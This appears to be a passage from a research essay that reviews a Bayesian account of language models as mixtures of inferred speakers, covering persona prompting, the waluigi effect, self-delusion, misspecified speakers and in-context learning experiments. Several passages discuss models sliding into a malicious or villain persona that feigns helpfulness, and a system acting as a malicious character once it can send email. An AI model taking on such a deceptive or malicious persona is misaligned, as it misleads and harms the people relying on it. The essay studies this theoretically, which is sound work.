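$$p(\text{trait} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{\lambda} p(\text{trait} \mid \lambda)\; p(\lambda \mid \text{text})$$

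In an invented population, 70% of authors are careful and 30% are careless. Careful authors open formally 80% of the time and get a certain medical fact right 90% of the time. For careless authors, the figures are 20% and 40%. Before reading anything, a reader should put the probability that the fact is right at 75%. The opening contains no medical information, but a formal one is four times as likely from a careful author, so it raises the probability that the author is careful to 90% and the probability that the fact is right to 85%. An informal opening instead lowers them to 37% and 58%.

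If careful and careless authors were equally formal, the formality of the opening would not help a model tell them apart. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about truth. They assume that no author is right about everything, so a model can connect a reliable source on medicine with a reliable source on economics only if the two have something else in common. That shared feature may be superficial. If it is formal prose, the model will also treat formally written falsehoods as true.

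Andreas describes an experiment by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that is consistent with this idea. They asked models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, and 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith". With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, fewer than 20% were truthful. Neither the professor prompt nor the conspiracy prompt contained information about the test questions. But the professor prompt described the professor's wish to answer truthfully, so some of the improvement may have come from that description rather than from an inference about what kind of person was answering.

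### The prediction as an average over speakers

With $s$ for the speaker, the posterior predictive is

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{s} p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, s)\; p(s \mid \text{text})$$

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, with an integral, to describe a base model in a dialogue. Its hidden variable includes the speaker's current emotions, beliefs and goals, so the same person in two moods counts as two sources. The formula doesn't determine how finely to divide the sources. Splitting the expert into a cheerful expert and a tired one leaves every prediction unchanged, as long as their weights add up to the original expert's weight and the weighted average of their predictions matches the original expert's predictions.

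The formula also suggests which text would be best for evoking a particular speaker. In *PICLe*, Choi and Li (2024) start from Bayes' rule for a target persona $\phi$ and a text $x$:

$$p(\phi \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \phi)}{p(x)}\; p(\phi)$$

A statement that the persona would often make is weak evidence of that persona if everyone else makes it too. "I enjoy spending time with friends" does little to distinguish a narcissist from other people. Choi and Li therefore chose the three statements with the largest value of $\log p(x \mid \phi) - \log p(x)$. They estimated the first term with a copy of the model fine-tuned on statements typical of the persona, and the second with the original model. They put the three statements in the prompt and tested whether the model agreed and disagreed with other statements as the persona would.

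Across 99 personas, the chat version of Llama 2 gave the right answer 65.5% of the time without examples, 79.7% with randomly chosen examples, 84.6% with examples that resembled the test statement, and 88.1% with examples chosen by likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio also worked best for two other models, Vicuna and GPT-J. We would expect these results if examples work as evidence about a persona, although a good selection method could succeed for other reasons.

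### Three possible advisers

The numbers in this example are invented. A reader reads practical tips by an unknown writer, who may be a careful expert (prior probability 0.90), a joker (0.09) or a malicious adviser (0.01). Of the sentences each would write, 10% of the expert's are wrong, 20% of the joker's and 30% of the malicious adviser's. A wrong sentence is therefore twice as likely from the joker as from the expert, and three times as likely from the malicious adviser as from the expert.

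If every sentence is wrong, the weights after four sentences are 0.90 for the expert, 0.09 × 2⁴ = 1.44 for the joker and 0.01 × 3⁴ = 0.81 for the malicious adviser. Dividing each weight by their total, 3.15, gives the posterior probabilities.

| Wrong sentences so far | Careful expert | Joker | Malicious adviser | Chance that the next is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
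| 2 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

A small prior delays the point at which the malicious adviser becomes more probable than the expert, but only a prior of exactly zero would rule him out. He starts at odds of 1 to 90 against the expert, and each wrong sentence triples those odds, so he is the more probable speaker after five. If his prior had been ten times smaller, it would have taken about two more wrong sentences.

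The expert is the most probable speaker for the first three sentences, the joker for the fourth and fifth, and the malicious adviser from the sixth on. The joker is ahead of the malicious adviser at first because his prior was nine times as high. A reader who stopped after five sentences would conclude that the writer was joking.

The evidence for the malicious adviser builds steadily, although his probability seems to jump from 0.07 after two sentences to 0.52 after six. His log odds against the expert start at −6.49 bits and rise by 1.58 bits with every sentence. The first two sentences take him almost halfway to even odds with the expert but raise his probability by only six percentage points. A sudden change of character in a model's output can therefore occur while evidence accumulates steadily. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports a gradual change of this kind. A chat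 model without a role prompt at first assigned a low probability to text written in a role, then adapted over several dozen tokens.

A real malicious adviser would be harder to detect, because 70% of his sentences are correct and each one is slight evidence for the expert. On average, the log odds of the malicious adviser over the expert would rise by only 0.22 bits per sentence, so it would take about 29 sentences for him to become as probable as the expert. His log odds over the joker would rise by 0.04 bits per sentence, and matching the joker's probability would take about 78 sentences.

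Eight wrong sentences in a row are also very unlikely from any of the three speakers. Even the malicious adviser would produce them less than once in 15,000 attempts. A fourth speaker who was always wrong would be far more likely to produce them, but Bayes' rule only compares the speakers on the list.

### The model's own words as evidence

A model's next prediction depends on its own earlier words just as it does on the user's. Andreas points out that information about the speaker therefore enters gradually and at random. The model doesn't have to start with any particular speaker, but once the word "sentient" is in the text, the rest has to come from someone who could have written that word.

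Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare conversation with a dialogue system to a game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it. Unless the model writes an object down in hidden notes, it need not settle on one, because each answer only has to be consistent with the earlier ones. If the person gives up, asks for the object and regenerates the reply several times, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with the game so far. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a dialogue system similarly maintains a distribution over characters and narrows it as the conversation goes on.

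For a model that has learned the mixture exactly, this gradual process gives the same result as choosing a speaker at the start and keeping to that choice. By the chain rule,

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}) = p(x_1, \ldots, x_T) = \sum_{s} p(s)\; p(x_1, \ldots, x_T \mid s)$$

The left side is the probability of generating a text token by token, and the right side is the probability of drawing a speaker from the prior and letting that speaker write the whole text. If a perfect model of the three advisers wrote many long texts from an empty prompt, about 90% would end up in the expert's voice, 9% in the joker's and 1% in the malicious adviser's.

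If the first sentence is wrong, which has probability 0.111, the probability of the malicious adviser rises from 0.010 to 0.027. If it is right, which has probability 0.889, the adviser's probability falls to 0.008. Weighted by how likely they are, the two outcomes average exactly 0.010, the starting value. This is the martingale property again. Falck and colleagues use a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob to show that a forecaster with this property also settles on one stable prediction in each run. The violations they found in real models appeared in longer runs. A user's messages can move the average in any direction because the model doesn't draw them from its own predictions.

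Cleo Nardo overlooked this point in an influential essay, *the waluigi effect mega post* (2023). Nardo described a language model's output as a blend of characters with roughly Bayesian weights, and argued that a prompt for a helpful character also evokes its opposite, a villain pretending to be helpful. Because the villain can drop the pretence at any moment, while a sincere character never turns out to have been a villain, Nardo concluded that a long enough conversation must end with the villain.

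Readers answered with a small calculation. Suppose that a sincere character always writes A, a villain writes A or B with equal probability, and each has a prior of one half. Each A doubles the odds that the character is sincere, so after ten A's in a row the probability of a villain is below 0.1%. The chance that a B ever appears approaches but never exceeds 50%, the villain's prior. Nardo had counted the villain's chances to write B but not the evidence against a villain that each A provides. Nardo conceded the point.

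Some of the readers noted that a limited context changes the calculation. If the model can use only the last twenty letters, the evidence against the villain stops growing after twenty As. The chance of a B stays at about one in 2.1 million per letter, so a B will appear eventually. The model won't remain the villain forever either, because he writes letters at random and a run of twenty As will eventually push every B out of the context. This also takes about 2.1 million letters on average, so the model would spend half its time as each character.

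Kang and colleagues conclude that when researchers use a base model to simulate a person, a prompt with a few demographic traits describes many possible people. Two runs from the same prompt may mention different jobs or families because each run has moved to a different part of that population, not because the model has made an error. To continue with the same person, researchers have to keep the new details in the context or start with a long life story that leaves fewer details open.

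Treating its own words as evidence causes a different problem for a model when the hidden variable includes facts about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. If the expert opens box 1, the model can correctly infer that the prize is there. If the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks each box half the time. But if it then treats its own choice like the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked, and it is wrong half the time.

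Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The remedy is to treat the model's choice $a$ as an intervention, written $do(a)$, which breaks the link between the choice and the prize's position $\theta$:

$$p(\theta \mid a) = 1 \;\text{ if } \theta = a, \qquad p(\theta \mid do(a)) = p(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

They imagine a fast-food chatbot that keeps saying that cheeseburgers are on the menu. In ordinary text, that sentence is good evidence about the menu because its writer has probably read the menu, but it is no evidence when a model produced it by guessing. A model that infers a knowledgeable speaker may therefore invent a fact in that speaker's voice and then build on it as if it were true.

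It is usually desirable for a model to treat the text it has generated as evidence about who is speaking. If it ignored its own sentences, it would pick again at random from the same three advisers before each sentence, and the text would switch between them. An invented speaker has no identity outside the text for the model to get wrong, but the menu does exist outside the text, so the model can be wrong about it.

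*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) suggests that developers can remove the delusion with further training. They first train a model on recordings, from which it learns the general structure of a task, and then fine-tune it on the right actions for an agent that has only the model's information. Chat models learn partly from their own outputs during reinforcement learning, so they may treat their own words differently than base models do. According to *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), chat models make more confident predictions after text they wrote themselves than after text by other models, even when all the models are playing the same character, such as a pirate or scientist. This may be partly because a model's own text is more probable under that model.

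Errors in a model's earlier output also affect what it writes later. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted mistakes into the record of a model's earlier turns. The more mistakes were inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. The speaker account predicts this result, since a record full of mistakes is evidence of a speaker who makes mistakes. But a model that merely copied patterns from its context would also become less accurate.

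### Conversations with several speakers

In a dialogue, the hidden variable becomes a list with one entry for each participant. For two people A and B, with turns $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ and $w(i)$ for the person who takes turn $i$, the posterior is

$$p(s_A, s_B \mid \text{text}) \propto p(s_A, s_B) \prod_{i} p(u_i \mid s_{w(i)}, u_1, \ldots, u_{i-1})$$

Each turn is direct evidence about the person who wrote it. The name at the start of a turn identifies that person, and without names a reader would also have to infer who wrote each turn. A name at the end of the context determines whose words come next, so the same model can write either side of the conversation.

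One person's words are also evidence about the other. On an invented forum, 80% of conversations are between an expert and a beginner, who are equally likely to write first. The rest are split equally between pairs of experts and pairs of beginners. If A writes first and B replies, the probability that B is an expert is 50% before anyone writes. Suppose A then asks a question that a beginner is nine times as likely as an expert to ask. The probability that A is a beginner rises to 90%, and the probability that B is an expert rises to 74%, even though B hasn't written anything yet.

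If A seems to be a beginner, B is more likely to be an expert, because the prior reflects that beginners tend to talk to experts. A's wording can also be direct evidence about B. "Yes, Your Honour" from A, for example, is strong evidence that B is a judge. A model that covers such cases has to make the probability of each turn depend on both speakers, not only the one who wrote it.

Language models distinguish between the participants in a conversation. In *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), models were given the first five turns of a human dialogue and then took over from one of the participants. They adapted their wording to the conversation, and did so differently depending on which participant they replaced. Unlike people, they tended to repeat whichever names and other proper nouns had come up most recently.

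In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic chat model, as it processed dialogues in which the human's and the Assistant's emotions were chosen independently. The model represented the current speaker's emotion and the other person's emotion in nearly unrelated ways. It used the same two kinds of representation for the human and the Assistant, and also for characters named "Person 1" and "Person 2". It therefore seems to organise emotions by who is currently speaking, rather than keeping a separate representation for each character. The representation of the other person's emotion also appeared to include how the current speaker might react to it.

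Many texts have an author as well as characters, and a description of a character is evidence about the author. Nardo describes a prompt that introduces a character with an IQ of 9000. Truthful authors don't write this, so the text is probably fiction, and in fiction such geniuses often make foolish mistakes. By this argument, extravagant praise in a prompt could make a model's answers worse. Adding that every word of the story is true wouldn't necessarily help, because an author of fiction could write that too.

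### Predicting a goal and having one

After eight wrong sentences, a model of the three advisers gives the malicious one a probability of 0.73 and predicts more bad advice. This doesn't imply that the model wants to harm anyone, because malice is a property of only one of the speakers it averages over, and the joker still has a probability of a quarter.

Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer approximate and partial versions of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these influence the output as a person's mental state influences what the person writes. In such contexts, he says, a model has beliefs and goals only in the sense that a robot's planning or mapping software has them. He doesn't think the model as a whole is an agent with something to communicate. If its training data come from people who contradict each other, there is no reason to expect it to have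 a single belief of its own about what they dispute.

The inference can also fail. GPT-3 continued the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" by explaining that the mother had always made it for the narrator when the narrator was a child. No author with coherent beliefs would write that. Andreas suggests several causes. Nobody labels the training text with its authors' beliefs, and learning hidden variables without labels often goes wrong. A person's complete beliefs and desires would not fit into the few thousand tokens models could process in 2022. And a network with a fixed number of layers can do only limited planning before each token. The last two limits matter less for current models, which can process far longer texts and write out their reasoning before they answer. Andreas also stresses that the experiments he reviews found only narrow pieces of beliefs and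 goals, and only in English.

Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the simulator, which is the base model plus the program that samples tokens from it, from the characters it produces. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none, and there is no true voice behind the characters. They add that this distinction offers little protection once a dialogue system can act. If it can send email, for example, a message it writes as a malicious character reaches a real person.

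Changing the prompt should help distinguish a speaker's goal from a goal of the model. If the goal belongs to a speaker inferred from the context, a prompt that points to someone else should remove it, whereas a goal built into the network would appear across many prompts and speakers. This test works best for base models, the main subject of Shanahan and colleagues' argument. If post-training gives one character almost all of the prior, as the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues suggests for the Assistant, that character's goals would also appear with nearly every prompt.

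## What the account assumes about pretraining text

The theorem of Xie and colleagues concerns an artificial corpus in which one hidden concept governs each entire document. If that concept is the speaker, each document must have the same single speaker throughout. Real corpora contain web pages, books, forum threads and transcripts, many of which have several speakers. The theory also requires that the speaker in the prompt be among those the model has learned, be able to write any text, and not be put at a disadvantage by the formatting. The model must also fit its corpus exactly. None of these assumptions holds strictly for real text. Some of the failures only slow the inference down, while others lead it to the wrong speaker.

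### One speaker per document

Andreas trained his toy network on an encyclopedia in which a single author wrote each article. He describes real documents more cautiously, as coherent "mostly, locally". Common kinds of text differ in how closely they match this single-author pattern.

| Kind of text | Who speaks | What stays the same | Signs of a change of speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed article | One author, often with an editor | The author | Few or none |
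| Forum thread | Many posters | The topic and the site's customs | User names, if the corpus keeps them |
| Novel with dialogue | A narrator and several characters | The author | Quotation marks and "she said", which novelists often omit |
| Interview | Two people | Both people | Names or "Q" and "A" |
| Quotation in an essay | The essayist and the person quoted | The essayist's reason for quoting | Quotation marks or indentation |

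Researchers usually label the documents in a corpus by topic, format or register (a kind of text defined by the situation it is used in, such as a news report or a recipe). These labels don't measure the share of documents with a single author, but they show that text with several voices is common. *Register Always Matters* (2025) uses an automatic classifier's labels for the English part of HPLT, a large web corpus. Among the categories with an obvious link to speakers, the largest was news and blogs. Discussion forums had slightly more than half as much text as that category, and about ten times as much as interviews and speeches. A news report normally has one or two named authors, but it also quotes people. Biber, Egbert and Davies likewise found that narrative was the most common register on the searchable web, and that some documents combine registers, such as storytelling and opinion.

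Web pages also contain text that nobody wrote as part of the document. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) describes raw pages in Dolma, an open corpus of over three trillion tokens, that mix the main text with navigation menus, unrelated lists and boilerplate. A cookie notice in the middle of an essay is not evidence about the essayist, so a good predictor has to learn to ignore it.

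The theory can accommodate a forum thread if the hidden source is a group of speakers, but a group is harder to identify than one person. With a thousand equally likely kinds of speaker, it takes about 10 bits of evidence to identify one speaker and about 50 to identify five independent participants in a thread. Each participant also writes only about a fifth of the text, so evidence about any one of them builds up more slowly.

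### Speakers who change without warning

Suppose a text has two possible speakers, A and B. After each sentence, the other speaker takes over with probability $q$, and nothing in the text marks the change. Let $p$ be the probability that A wrote the current sentence. A writes the next one if A is speaking and continues, or if B is speaking and stops:

$$p' = (1-q)\,p + q\,(1-p)$$

Writing $O = p/(1-p)$ for the odds on A, this becomes

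$$O' = \frac{(1-q)\,O + q}{q\,O + (1-q)}$$

When $q$ is below one half, $O'$ cannot exceed $(1-q)/q$, however large $O$ becomes. With $q = 0.05$, the limit is 19, because even a reader who is certain that A wrote the last sentence should give A only a 95% chance of writing the next. The reader then multiplies $O'$ by the next sentence's likelihood ratio, and the cycle repeats. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived this rule for decisions about two alternating sources of noisy data. They also found that people judging such sources adjusted to the rate of switching, though imperfectly.

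The same equation shows how old evidence fades. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2q)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $q = 0.05$, each sentence that either speaker could have written moves the probability a tenth of the way toward 50%. After twenty such sentences, a probability of 95% falls to about 55%.

This makes a large difference when the speaker changes. Suppose a reader starts with even odds between A and B, and A writes twenty sentences, each twice as likely from A as from B. A reader who assumes a fixed speaker reaches odds of about a million to one for A. If B then takes over and writes sentences that are twice as likely from B, this reader needs 21 of them before B becomes more probable. A reader who allows for switching never goes above about 19 to 1 for A, and needs only three of B's sentences.

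The limit applies to changes that the reader cannot see. In an interview that names the speaker before each turn, a reader can track each person separately, and what the guest said ten minutes ago is still just as informative about the guest. In a novel, evidence about the author can accumulate over hundreds of pages, while evidence about who is speaking starts again with every line of dialogue. A good predictor therefore has to use the kind of document to infer how often speakers change. If hidden changes occur once in a thousand sentences, the limit rises to 999 to 1.

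Large models can make predictions of this kind, at least for artificial sequences. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen and Llama models sequences from 234 hidden Markov models. With enough context, the models' accuracy often approached that of an algorithm given the true probabilities. They needed more context when the hidden state changed slowly. If the states were two equally persistent speakers and each step were a sentence, the speaker would change every four or eight sentences in the faster settings and every 40 or 200 in the slower ones. Much ordinary prose is at the slow end. But these models also had to learn from the sequence how each state behaves, whereas a model that has already learned its speakers only has to recognise them.

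### Speakers missing from the corpus

A user can easily invent a character unlike anyone in the corpus, but Bayes' rule compares only the speakers the model knows.

Let $P$ be the distribution of the new character's sentences, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be two speakers from the corpus. If the sentences are independent, the average evidence per sentence for $s_1$ over $s_2$ approaches

$$\frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(\text{text} \mid s_1)}{p(\text{text} \mid s_2)} \;\to\; KL(P \,\|\, s_2) - KL(P \,\|\, s_1)$$

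The posterior concentrates on whichever of the two speakers has the smaller divergence from the truth, even if neither is a good match. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove more generally that the posterior concentrates near the available distributions with the smallest KL divergence from the true one. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by example that this requires more than the usual assumption that the prior puts some weight near the closest distribution. For a short list of speakers who all give the text a reasonable probability, the law of large numbers is enough to prove the result.

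The nearest speaker in this sense may not be the one a person would choose, because KL divergence heavily penalises a speaker who almost never does something that the new character does often. For example, suppose the new character is a doctor who swears in 10% of sentences and makes a false claim in 5%, and the corpus contains only a polite expert and an internet troll. The expert makes false claims as often as the doctor but swears in only one sentence in ten thousand. The troll swears in 20% of sentences and makes a false claim in 40%. If swearing and falsehood are independent, the doctor's divergence is 0.86 bits per sentence from the expert and 0.53 bits from the troll. Twenty typical sentences from the doctor therefore multiply the odds on the troll by about 93. A model limited to these two speakers would then expect about 40% of sentences to contain a false claim, even though the doctor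 is as truthful as the expert.

The problem disappears if the model has learned manners and truthfulness as separate traits that it can combine freely, because the possible speakers then include a foul-mouthed expert. Xie and colleagues similarly suggest that if a concept has separate parts for meaning and syntax, a model might handle tasks that combine familiar parts in new ways. The theory's predictions for an invented character therefore depend on whether the model has learned whole characters or traits that it can recombine.

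Two speakers may also be equally near. The evidence then favours neither on average, so the odds between them drift up and down at random instead of settling. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, note that such ties make the long-run behaviour considerably more complicated.

Their paper is mainly about a different problem, that the posterior's confidence can be badly wrong. In their example, a statistician estimates an average, assuming the data have a standard deviation of 1. If the true figure is 10, the 95% intervals are ten times too narrow and contain the true average only about 16% of the time. More data don't help, because the intervals stay ten times too narrow as they shrink. Similarly, a 99% posterior probability for the troll would mean only that he explains the text much better than the expert does. Checking how surprising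 the text would be from a troll could reveal a poor fit, but Bayes' rule doesn't include that check.

### Format and topic as evidence of character

Applied to speakers, the theorem's condition on delimiters means that line breaks, bullet points and name labels shouldn't make any speaker more likely than another. Real text doesn't meet this condition, because bullet points suggest a technical writer more than a novelist, and labelled turns suggest the kinds of people who appear in transcripts.

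The damage is probably smaller than in the theorem's worst case, where the same bias can recur with every example. In real text, a format is strong evidence of who is writing when it first appears, but its continuation adds little. The first bullet point may be four times as likely from the technical writer, but after three bullet points almost anyone would write a fourth, so the fourth has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

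Topic is harder to separate from character, because people choose what to write about. In a hypothetical corpus, promoters of dubious investments write 5% of all documents, and cryptocurrency is the topic of 40% of their documents and 1% of everyone else's. If a document is about cryptocurrency, the odds that a promoter wrote it are 40 times higher, rising from 1:19 to about 2:1. That is a probability of 68% before the text shows any sign of salesmanship.

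Within this corpus, the inference is correct. It goes wrong when the people who write prompts differ from those who wrote the corpus. If a regulator wrote neutral notes about cryptocurrency, the model would also assign a high probability to a promoter having written them, and it would be too likely to continue them with a sales pitch. Formal prose can mislead the model in the same way when its author is careless or dishonest.

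An experiment on speaker inference therefore has to keep the topic and register constant. The relevant quantity is the likelihood ratio within a topic:

$$\frac{p(\text{text} \mid \text{topic}, A)}{p(\text{text} \mid \text{topic}, B)}$$

If two prompts differ in both topic and tone, a change in the model's output could reflect either.

Developers can also change these correlations, perhaps without intending to. *Organize the Web* (2025) describes a tool that labels web pages separately by topic and format. Its developers labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens and found that rebalancing the categories improved models' performance on later tasks. Rebalancing changes the population of speakers too. Doubling the share of cryptocurrency pages in the invented corpus would nearly double the share of the corpus written by cryptocurrency enthusiasts, if those pages were still a small part of it.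 It would not change the 68%, because the mix of authors within the topic would stay the same. To change that figure, developers would have to select pages by author or tone within each topic.

### Text the speaker would never write

The theorem also requires the true concept to give every text a nonzero probability. The output layer of a language model gives every token some probability, so zeros don't occur in practice, but very small probabilities have nearly the same effect. Suppose a gentle narrator quotes a threat that the narrator would be a million times less likely to write than a violent rival would. The quotation counts as 20 bits of evidence against the narrator. If each ordinary sentence provides half a bit in the narrator's favour, it takes 40 sentences to offset the quotation.

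This calculation assumes that the speaker never changes. If a model allows for hidden switches, one out-of-character sentence has a much smaller lasting effect, because the possibility of a switch limits the odds in both directions. With $q = 0.05$, the odds on the narrator are at least 1 to 19 at the start of the next sentence, a deficit of at most 4.2 bits. A model that has learned from texts with quotations should therefore recover quickly after a quotation. Allowing for switches also prevents the model from ever becoming very confident about who is speaking.

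### An almost perfect fit

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) show in *Position* that the theorem's conclusion can fail for a model that fits its corpus almost perfectly. For the same mixture of hidden Markov models and any positive KL divergence, however small, they construct a model that is within that divergence of the true distribution but answers sufficiently long prompts wrongly.

The construction works because KL divergence weights every error by how often the text occurs. Suppose a kind of prompt makes up one in a billion documents. The correct answer should have a probability of 60% and a wrong answer 40%, but a model gives them 1% and 99%. The error adds about three bits to the loss whenever the prompt occurs, but only three billionths of a bit per document on average. No realistic measurement of the training loss would detect it. Prompts with a string of unnatural jumps are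 rare enough for such errors to go undetected, and so are carefully constructed conversations with an unusual character.

Reizinger and colleagues also trained transformers on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. They gave the networks beginnings that no valid string could have, such as "abaa". Ordinary training doesn't determine how to continue these, but the networks still produced equal numbers of a's and b's 43.7% of the time. Networks with extra training on helpful or misleading continuations reached the same loss on valid strings but had very different success rates on invalid beginnings.

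Xie and colleagues found a similar case in their experiments. On one of their artificial corpora, a 16-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 and an in-context accuracy of 85%. An LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but an accuracy of 96%. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee good inference from unusual prompts. Good inference must also depend on the network's design, how training proceeds and what the corpus contains.

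### Which features of real text produce in-context learning

The mixture theory predicts that a model learns to use its context because distant parts of a document share a hidden source. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the narrower idea that models learn this from parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template. In a medical abstract, for example, "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013" form such a pair. To find these pairs, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on earlier phrases and measured whether this improved its prediction of a later one.

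Chen and colleagues then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one and continued training four GPT-2 models on the damaged text. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying a word, and measured how far accuracy exceeded chance.

| What the random tokens replaced | Average relative loss of in-context accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ends of parallel structures | 51.1% |
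| Ends of parallel structures, leaving exact repetitions intact | 37.9% |
| Tokens that depend on distant context but are not in parallel structures | 17.5% |
| The same number of randomly chosen tokens | 1.5% |

Removing parallel structures specifically impaired learning from the prompt. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same tasks, those trained without parallel structures did about as well as those trained on randomly damaged text. The two phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average, in windows of 1,024 tokens, so the models could predict better by using text from well before the current sentence.

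These results support the idea that shared structure within a document teaches a model to learn from its context. They are weaker evidence that this structure reflects who is speaking. An author's habits can produce parallel phrases, but so can a table or the standard layout of a medical abstract. Other long-range dependencies, which might include a consistent voice, mattered less, though none of the nine tasks required a model to adopt a voice. All four models had already learned from undamaged text, so the experiment partly measured how easily they could unlearn a skill. The largest had about 1.6 billion parameters.

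Exact repetition is the simplest form of parallel structure. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) reports many repeated sequences, some of them 20 tokens long, within 2,048-token windows of Wikipedia and two web corpora. The number varied with the kind of text. Such repetition resembles burstiness, the tendency of a word to appear several times close together and then not at all for a long time. In image classification experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2022, burstiness in the training data made networks rely more on their context and less on information stored in their weights.

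Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much repetition is necessary. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever followed it. If "Marie" preceded "Curie" once, the head makes "Curie" more likely after the next "Marie". Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small networks on artificial text with word-pair statistics from a web corpus. They varied how often a token recurs after an earlier pair and how reliably the same token follows it again. Their fitted boundary for the formation of induction heads is

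$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

The same token has to follow about 37% of the time if recurrences make up 10% of tokens, and about 89% of the time if they make up only 1%. Heads that met the main criterion never formed in text where each token was independent of the one before, however much repetition the researchers added.

Copying of this kind is a possible alternative to speaker inference. A model that reuses a pirate's phrases will sound like a pirate without representing one, but it would have more trouble predicting what the pirate thinks about a subject that hasn't come up. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test in which copying a nearby example gives a different answer from combining information across the whole prompt. About a third of the 17 models preferred the copied answer, a few showed no clear preference,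 and the rest preferred the combined answer. Training on synthetic documents that define endings and later ask about them shifted models towards the combined answer. Models may therefore learn more from documents in which later text depends on combining earlier facts than they do from repetition.

The range of sources in a corpus also matters. Azizian and Hasan (2025) report in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* that pretraining distributions with heavy tails, in which extreme cases are relatively common, make it easier to select the right task when prompts differ from the training data, but make generalisation worse, especially when data are scarce. They tested this on numerical processes, not text. If the result carries over to speakers, a corpus with many eccentric authors would help a model recognise an unusual character from a strange prompt, but the model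 would need more text to learn how each author writes.

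## Experiments on small models trained on known sources

Researchers who generate their own training corpus know every source in it and how common each one is, so they can calculate what an ideal Bayesian reader would predict and compare a trained network with it. Nobody can do this calculation for a web corpus, because nobody knows all of its hidden sources. Researchers can also test the network on sources they deliberately left out of the corpus.

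### Five hidden concepts

Xie and colleagues built such a corpus, called GINC, to match their theorem. Each hidden state combines an entity, such as a particular person, with a property, such as first name or nationality. A ten-by-ten table gives the token for each combination. The entity stays the same from one token to the next at least 90% of the time, while the property changes quickly. A concept is a set of transition probabilities between properties. GINC has five equally common concepts and 1,000 training documents totaling about 10 million tokens.

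The test prompts contained up to 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens, all from one concept. The correct answer was always the most probable token under that concept, so there was no unavoidable error. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, as the theorem predicts. With 64 examples of ten tokens, it also depended on the network and the size of the vocabulary:

| Network | 50 tokens in vocabulary | 100 tokens | 150 tokens |
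|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

The gap between 12 and 16 layers is within the margin of error. A larger vocabulary makes the task easier, even though there are more possible answers, because each token narrows down the current hidden state, which the network has to infer as well as the concept. Xie and colleagues filled the table's 90 non-delimiter cells with random tokens. With a vocabulary of 50, each token occupies about two cells on average, so it often leaves the state uncertain. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network inferred the wrong concept.

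Xie and colleagues then changed the data in three ways to find out what in-context learning depends on. When all the training documents came from a single concept, accuracy stayed flat however many examples the prompt contained. A network trained on such a corpus does not need to infer which rules apply to a document. In-context learning also failed when the training data had random transitions, even though the data included every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, so exposure to the individual transitions was not enough. It failed again when the network had trained on the usual five concepts but the prompts came from five new ones. The theorem does not cover that case, because it assumes that the true concept is in the mixture.

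All three tests used the four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 50, the weakest combination in the table. A stronger network, or one trained on more than five concepts, might have performed better on new ones.

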